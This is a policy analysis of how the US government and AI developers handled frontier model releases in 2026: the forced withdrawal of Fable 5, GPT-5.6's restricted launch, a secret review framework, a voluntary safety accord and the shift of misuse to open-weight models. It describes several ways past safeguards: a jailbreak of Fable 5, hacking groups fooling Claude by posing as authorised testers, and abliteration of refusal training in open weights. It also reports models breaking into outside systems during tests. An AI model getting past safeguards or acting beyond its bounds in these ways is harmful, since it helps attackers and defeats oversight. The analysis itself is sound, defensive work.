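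The May draft included a 90-day window before release, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be examining about six models at any time with 90-day reviews, but about two with 30-day reviews (6 × 30 ÷ 90). A small staff could more plausibly manage two, though it would have less time to find problems in each.

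The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. The research service adds that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract thieves.

Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* was more favourable, because a compulsory scheme would need a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Sacks had feared that such testing could lead to a compulsory scheme.

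### Why Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable release several times and that nobody had objected.

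Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Using a simple method, the researchers got the model to identify several weaknesses in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness.

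On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter placing the models under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, three days after Fable 5 became public.

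The officials first made a request and used compulsion only when it failed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Refusing therefore carried a penalty, but the order signed ten days earlier did not mention one.

It is doubtful whether the jailbreak justified this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses, and that all eight models the company tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic wanted this result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could have repeated the test. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government had overreacted because the researchers had asked the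 kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

Officials had less than a day to judge this, and the underlying model was better at breaking into software than all but the most skilled people. They may have thought that if one simple trick worked, a worse one might follow. That would have been a reasonable ground for a short pause to check, but it is a weak one for an order that gave no details and no end date.

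### What changed before 1 July

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this makes it less likely that a dangerous one gets through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the company's view, Amazon's method had unlocked only routine defensive work within this margin, and none of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

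Anthropic nevertheless worked closely with the government to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. CAISI, the American testing institute, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

When the new filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same weaknesses and write the same exploit code. A person who wanted that help may therefore still get it in the same conversation, unless the older model's own safeguards stop the request. The filter closed the gap that had alarmed officials, but it probably prevented few attacks.

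Anthropic concedes that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* lists this among the main points of the episode.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was still available only to selected American organisations.

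On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government. It would give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common standard for the industry. Some of these commitments extended the testing it had done with CAISI since 2024. Others included new and fairly specific promises, such as showing officials its threat reports before publishing them. The commitments were all voluntary, though Anthropic made them after 18 days without its best product.

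Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first two measures and higher on the third. If such a scale had existed in June, the two sides would at least have known what they disagreed about. Companies that write their own scale have a reason to make most jailbreaks look minor, so officials would need to help set the scores.

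### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month. At the government's request, it gave access to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limit applied even to Luna, the version OpenAI designed for speed and low cost.

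The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy raised the concerns. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model.

OpenAI's own rules did not require the delay. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) concludes that Sol does not reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete one by itself. OpenAI went along with the request as the quickest way to a broad release, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the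 administration had cleared a broad launch.

OpenAI describes its decision as voluntary, in contrast to what happened to Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). It was free to refuse, but it had just seen what could follow a refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a limited launch costs a developer $50 million and a forced withdrawal costs $300 million. The developer loses less by agreeing if it thinks the chance of a forced withdrawal if it refuses is above 50 ÷ 300, or one in six. Before 12 June it could have put that chance close to zero, but two weeks later it would have been reckless to do so. A government that has forced one withdrawal may therefore be able to get developers to agree without forcing another.

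### Is this licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that these steps amount to licensing in practice. Conner accepts that no single step is a licence. But he argues that the government now sets the standard for the strongest models, decides who gets them early and tells companies when they may release them to everyone, although Congress has never explicitly given it that authority.

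Officials' statements support this reading. One official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. When Fable 5 returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve" it, according to Paubox, a secure email company.

The administration says it works with companies instead of regulating them. The vice president praised this approach at a September event, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The June order explicitly disclaims licensing. Officials told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed Mythos, and that they wanted time to make sure the government's own defences were ready.

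The administration is right about the law, since a developer that releases a model without asking breaks no rule in the June order. In practice, though, the two leading American developers each needed the government's consent that summer before the public could use their best model. For a company planning a launch, that is much like licensing, but without the safeguards that make licensing tolerable, such as published criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal.

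Former officials from both Republican and Democratic administrations have criticised this. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS reported, and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance.

Few of these critics object to the government having the power to stop a release. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar view on the day access to its models was suspended. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law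 sets out a fair and transparent process.

The process matters because a government can use the same power for other purposes. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. Anthropic had been in a bitter dispute with the government since February over military uses of Claude. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the order of 12 June, but without published criteria the company can't show that it was treated as any other company would have been.

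### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework for early access around the start of August. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued.

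On 30 October the government refused to release any records on the AI framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of 30 withheld records, totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws and internal deliberations. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September.

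Some secrecy makes sense, because if the NSA published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn what the agency worries about. But the June order calls for classifying only the tests, not the framework. An attacker would learn very little from how long a review lasts, who chooses the partners or how a developer can object.

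Some developers have read the framework. Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies saw the text while open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish it. A small developer that cannot read the terms cannot judge whether to join or whether its next model would qualify.

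Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether a developer that joins may share its model with foreign governments. If it may not share the model, the framework could weaken other agreements. Britain's AISI helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the June release, which required access to the model.

### The accord of September 2026

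On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. The immediate reason was that AI models had repeatedly broken into outside computer systems during tests. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

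The companies promised four layers of control. Each company would set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor would check that the controls work. A board committee would then read their reports.

Each layer is there to catch failures in the one before it. On the same day, *The New York Times* reported evidence that this is necessary: OpenAI's executives had dismissed warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Executives who want to launch can easily overrule an internal team that reports to them. An auditor who reports to the board is harder to ignore, though the company still chooses and hires the auditor.

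The accord's controls mostly concern models that misbehave on their own rather than people who misuse them, and its reported terms do not mention fraud, weapons or refusals. The controls could still help reduce misuse indirectly, because a company that closely monitors what its models do will probably notice some customers who misuse them.

The signers disagreed about what the accord meant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start, while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. The text is consistent with both views, since it acknowledges that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

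The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had previously committed to them. The 2023 pledges had the same weakness. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, was more positive and thought the accord balanced room for innovation with regulation.

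Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI. As Duball observes, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which might have pursued a company for breaking the accord.

The accord produced few visible results in its first two months. In early December officials from the White House's AI task force met the six companies and set a deadline for choosing auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the date as 31 December, with standards for the controls and reviews by the boards to follow in January. The deadlines are an improvement, since the Seoul commitments showed that companies respond to a date. But the order is odd, because the companies will pick their auditors before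 settling the standards for what the auditors will examine.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signers already have outsiders working inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its own employees. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November.

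These evaluators do part of what the accord's auditors are supposed to do. They are independent, they see far more than an outside tester would, and they can report what they find. But the accord calls for auditors to check whether a company's whole system of controls works and to report to its board. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, so even if each does excellent work, parts of the system could go unchecked. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI would also need auditors, and METR's six people at Anthropic can't cover them.

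The right to publish is the most valuable part of these arrangements. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The reported terms of the accord include no commitments to the public. An auditor could find serious failures, report them to the board and meet every requirement of the accord without the company's customers ever hearing of the failures.

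Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act. However, METR is freer to publish than bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential.

It is too early to tell whether the evaluators reduce misuse. They would help most by examining how the companies handle suspicious accounts, which outsiders almost never see. Six people with the same access as employees could read a sample of flagged conversations and check how often staff made the right decision.

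### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages. According to a summary on the news site Digg, the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

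On 5 December the companies replied publicly with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and did not announce a pause.

Unlike the request about Fable 5, this one concerned knowledge. Officials can order a company to switch off a model, but they can do little to stop the discovery of a weakness once several groups have the tools to find it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay within one country or a few companies.

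The NSA's interests are also mixed. It protects American systems but also reads foreign communications, so it might prefer to keep some weaknesses secret and unrepaired. The companies have to weigh its request knowing that, under the June order, the NSA also decides which of their models count as covered. Their decision not to announce a pause suggests that companies can still decline some government requests. The NSA's pressure may have contributed to the new safeguards, or the companies may have planned them anyway.

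### Effects on users and on misuse

Ordinary users lost Fable 5 for about 18 days and waited at least 12 days for GPT-5.6. The tighter filter on Fable 5 has lasted longer. The government almost certainly caused these changes, because Anthropic had already released its model, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned open access for GPT-5.6 until the government intervened. No other arrangement with American developers provides such clear evidence of what a company would have done otherwise.

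There is very little evidence that the withdrawal reduced misuse. Neither the government nor the companies have published a count of attacks with and without the models. During those weeks, criminals could still use older models that, in Anthropic's tests, did just as well at the task that had worried Amazon. Defenders who relied on Fable 5 to find flaws in their own software also lost access to it.

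FAR.AI's tests in July are slightly more encouraging, since the two models that withstood them were the two that the government had held back. But both companies had worked hard on their safeguards before the government intervened. OpenAI, for example, had used over 700,000 computing hours on automated attacks against its own defences. The delay may have strengthened the safeguards further, but nobody has shown that it did.

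A delay could do more good by giving defenders a head start. Suppose a new model makes it possible to find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and the trusted partners together repair 20 a day. They would repair 240 in 12 days, leaving 760 open to attackers at release, or 600 in 30 days. Doubling the number of partners might achieve as much as doubling the wait, without keeping the model from the public for longer. The government could test this by publishing how many flaws the 20 or so companies with early access to GPT-5.6 found and fixed before the broad launch.

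Anthropic could also have searched its stored conversations for earlier uses of Amazon's method. It keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, so on 12 June it should still have had all of them from the three days the model was public. The company has not published any such search. It said on 12 June that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that had led to harm.

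## Misuse that moves to models outside the agreements

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, other models could still find the same software weaknesses. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American agreement covers. People blocked on one model can switch to one outside the agreements, which can cancel much of what an agreement achieves. This switching is hard to observe because a developer usually cannot see what people do after they leave.

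### A campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China, and became Japan's prime minister later that month. The six-part plan included accusing her of far-right leanings and sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing but later came back.

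At the end of October the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The report closely followed the refused plan but left out Inner Mongolia. It also mentioned a hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for the hashtag and found a small number of posts using it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October onwards, alongside memes attacking her. The campaign almost certainly went ahead, because the hashtag is so unusual and the dates fit so well.

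It is much less clear what tools the campaign used. The posts do not appear to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so somebody probably used another company's image model. In a different report, the user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim was about the wider operation rather than this campaign. The user also claimed that 300 people in the province did such work, so people there may have written the plan themselves.

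The campaign failed. By late November, none of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. By the user's count, the platforms had taken down almost 200 of its accounts within days.

ChatGPT's refusal probably doesn't explain this failure. The same OpenAI report describes a Russian network that produced seven posts from a single ChatGPT prompt. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. Follower count seems to have mattered far more than the text. The accounts attacking Takaichi were mostly new, and a better plan would not have given them an audience.

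The refusal therefore seems to have prevented very little. But one case can't show how often people carry on after a refusal, and this one came to light only because the user returned to the same account and showed ChatGPT a status report. Someone who gave up or moved to DeepSeek for good would not have done that. If OpenAI had banned the account as soon as ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, ChatGPT would not have gone on to edit the operation's paperwork, but OpenAI would have lost its best evidence that the campaign went ahead.

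### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The increase in AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026 affected far more people. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model operate hacking tools with little supervision. Companies normally use these frameworks to test their own defences.

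The NCSC wrote that attackers combined frameworks, which need a model to direct them, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the connection through which other programs use a model, and an illegal reseller sells access without the developer's permission. The model may well be one whose developer has signed an agreement. The NCSC's statement therefore covers both people who use models outside the agreements and people who get around account bans on models inside them. It includes no estimate of how many did each and no count of incidents.

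The best-documented case involves ARTEX, the framework getting the most attention at the time. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a Chinese espionage group that ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, mostly foreign ministries and other government bodies, in at least 14 countries in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of them.

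Even this case doesn't demonstrate displacement. An attack counts as displacement only if a safeguard stopped the attacker elsewhere, and no public account of that autumn's attacks traces an attacker from one model to the next. The group used two models, so it is hard to tell how much it depended on DeepSeek. It may also have chosen DeepSeek because it was cheap or familiar, without a better-protected model ever refusing its requests.

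In Japan, the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) ("recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access") counts 166 reports in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. The whole previous fiscal year had 1,256 reports, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

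These figures count reports rather than attacks. The commission warns that they are provisional, and that when a company has handed its data to a contractor, both may report the same event. If hackers broke into a contractor that held data for 50 companies, the commission could receive 51 reports. Ten such attacks would account for 510 of the 830. Duplicate reports may become more common, judging by a December news item, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). On the other hand, the count leaves out banks and telecommunications companies, which report to other authorities.

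The commission's figures don't record whether an attacker used AI, so nobody can work out from the 830 reports how many attacks involved an open-weight model, a covered model or no model. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", and News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports concern that the hackers used Chinese models. Both may be right, since the timing fits the British and American warnings.

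The FBI's warning of 5 December has the same limitation. It said that campaigns using AI had targeted organisations in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau did not identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible. Earlier that week, the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI called ARTEX one example of a wider shift towards automated attacks. The warning is about frameworks, and an attacker can connect a framework to different models.

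Some evidence suggests that the frameworks mattered more than any advance in the models. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said that attackers were getting good results from older DeepSeek models with weak safeguards. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one of his examples, an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to look for one, and within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a weakness. The NCSC also found that none of the attacks it had seen exploited a new weakness. If old models and old weaknesses were enough, safeguards on the newest models could have prevented only some of these attacks.

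Better records would let researchers measure displacement. CrowdStrike can sometimes identify an attacker's models because the attacker has left a server open. If police and security companies recorded the model in every such case, researchers could compare how often attackers used each model before and after a developer tightened its safeguards. A fall in attacks using that developer's model would suggest displacement if attacks using DeepSeek rose to match, or that the safeguards had stopped people if there was no such rise.

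### Why open-weight models weaken agreements

Refusal training stays in the published weights, but users can remove it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one pattern of activity inside each model. With this pattern suppressed, the models answered harmful requests and otherwise worked almost as well as before. This method is the basis of abliteration, and it doesn't need the large computers that trained the model. Users can also leave out the filters.

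When people run a model on their own computers, the developer has no accounts to ban and no conversations to monitor, so its promises to share information about threats do little to reduce misuse.

The developer can't recall the copies either. The same problem arose with ARTEX, a hacking framework rather than a model, which its author published for anyone to download in July 2026 and withdrew on 8 October. Copies and a paid edition remained in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so not every panel indicates criminal use, but withdrawing the tool clearly did not stop it from spreading.

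Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the one precaution that still works after a model is published. It would be much harder in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model that can find and repair software faults has learned most of what is needed to exploit them.

### How much time a safeguard buys

In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. In the jailbreak test, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. CAISI also tested agents, versions of the models that carry out tasks by themselves. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had planted in the material they were working with. The likely victim of such an attack is the agent's own user.

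DeepSeek's models were also less capable. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI later found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking still trailed the leading American models.

CAISI has a mandate to support American industry, which is a reason to seek confirmation elsewhere. Britain's AISI took part in the July 2026 tests that found weak safeguards in Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Loui's account of DeepSeek is also consistent with CAISI's findings. The difference between 94% and 8% matters mostly for people who use DeepSeek through a website or another hosted service. Someone who has downloaded the weights could remove a model's refusal training, so a model that scored 8% would be only slightly harder for them to misuse. The gap in capability matters more for them, since they can't easily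 add abilities that the model lacks.

In cybersecurity, the most recent estimate of this gap is four to seven months (AISI, July 2026). A safeguard on the leading model may therefore keep a given ability from determined attackers for only about that long.

In this invented example, a new model gives attackers an ability that they would use in 100 attacks a month for two years, or 2,400 in all. The developer's safeguards stop 60% of them. At first no other model has the ability, but an open-weight model later catches up. The table gives the number of attacks prevented over the two years.

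| | Open model catches up after 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who is stopped then switches | 240 | 420 |
| Half of them switch | 840 | 930 |

The safeguards prevent 10% to 17.5% of the attacks if everyone switches, and 35% to 39% if only half do. In this example, how many people switch matters much more than three extra months of lag, so a government would learn more from measuring switching than from estimating the lag more exactly.

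The lag applies to each ability separately. By the time an open-weight model matches today's best closed model, developers will probably have released a stronger one, and safeguards can limit misuse of its new abilities for another few months. Attackers would always be behind, but their abilities would keep improving.

By AISI's estimate, an open-weight model would reach the level of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between about August and November 2026. If Loui is right that attackers were content with older models, the rise in attacks didn't depend on another model matching Mythos, even though the rise overlaps with that period.

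Developers may have some influence over the lag. Google reports an increase in "distillation attacks", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. It saw private companies doing this frequently. If copying helps open-weight models catch up, detecting it makes safeguards last longer as well as protecting trade secrets. A developer that agrees to look for criminals among its customers could use some of the same tools to detect mass copying.

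### What safeguards on leading models can still achieve

Defenders can use a few months to repair their systems, and there are signs that they do. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and that the team behind Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both could be true if attackers were mostly using AI to find old faults faster.

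But a repair protects only the organisations that install it. According to the NCSC, good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw that autumn, so most victims had already had time to fix the problem. Another four to seven months would probably not have helped them much. Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders for now because defenders can't yet give it as much freedom (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* adds that attackers have an advantage because they can choose among countless weaknesses, while defenders have to fix all of them. Delay is most useful where a few organisations can repair something for everyone, as the makers of browsers and operating systems can with automatic updates.

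Safeguards may also discourage unskilled people, because finding another model, renting a server and setting up a framework takes effort that someone acting on impulse may not make. But the effort required is falling. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets now sell jailbroken models and complete hacking services, so criminals can buy tools they lack the skill to build. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* similarly concludes from Anthropic's data that AI allowed attackers with little skill to work at the level of much more capable ones.

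The strongest models matter most for the worst harms. On 1 December the NCSC responded to news that two models had beaten the hardest hacking test AISI had built, calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). No one has reported an open-weight model that can do the same. If a model could help someone shut down a power grid or make a biological weapon, keeping it from attackers for six months would matter a great deal, even if it did nothing about ordinary break-ins. This seems to me the best argument for concentrating agreements on the leading developers, but it justifies them only as protection against rare disasters and doesn't show that they have reduced everyday crime.

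Much misuse still takes place on models that agreements cover. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in *WIRED*, describes attacks between May and August 2026. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, and some of DeepSeek's models. All four got around the safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. One broke into at least 15 organisations in its campaign against Argentine healthcare.

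These groups could have used DeepSeek for everything, but they made the effort to deceive Claude. They probably found Claude better at the work, so losing access to it would have hindered them. However, CrowdStrike could study these groups only because they had left their servers open, and more careful groups may choose different models. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving work to AI.

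Developers' threat reports contain many more cases. In 2025 Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets, with "a handful of successful intrusions", according to the law and security journal Just Security. The group split the work into small tasks and passed them off to Claude as help with fixing weaknesses. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write advertisements and manipulative messages to Indonesian men. The scam likely defrauded hundreds of people a month. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes people running covert influence accounts who asked ChatGPT for code to manage their social media logins.

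Better safeguards and quicker bans could have hindered all of these operations, at least for a while. But readers can't tell from the reports what share of misuse happens on covered models, because each developer sees only the misuse of its own models. Mishcon de Reya points out that capable attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understate what they do.

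### Reaching open models through hosts and Chinese developers

The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, so most people who want the full model rent a powerful server or use a company that runs the model for them. A company that runs the model can do much of what a closed developer does, including filtering requests and banning accounts, and a government could ask it to make the same promises.

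This would miss attackers who have their own servers, and smaller versions of R1 that run on a good laptop. A company that only rents out computers also can't easily see what customers do with them, and customers have good reasons to want that privacy. The company could at least check who its customers are, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to do this for foreign customers. A criminal could get around such a rule with a stolen identity or a server in another country.

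Governments could also approach the sites that distribute models. Hugging Face, the best-known of them, signed the Paris Call, but the declaration only acknowledges the risk that users will remove safeguards. A site could promise to take down versions altered to stop refusing requests, or to ask for identification before a person downloads the most capable models. These measures would make such models harder to find, but they would not remove existing copies, and people could still share files directly or use a site in another country, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

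The law limits what governments can do beyond asking. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the constitutional right to free speech protects computer source code. Whether it also protects model weights is unsettled, but a ban on publishing them would certainly be challenged in court. American export controls, which worked against Anthropic's closed models in June, generally don't apply to software that anyone can already download. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to act on illegal material once they know about it, but an altered model isn't necessarily illegal just because it answers more questions. The act also forbids governments from making hosts monitor everything they store.

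The EU's AI Act does apply to Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, but its strictest duties may miss some of the models attackers use. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its initial training took about

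6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

operations. That is a third of the 10²⁵ at which the law presumes systemic risk. The Commission can designate a smaller model, and newer Chinese models may exceed the threshold anyway. But if it ordered a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, the order would not reach the copies people already had.

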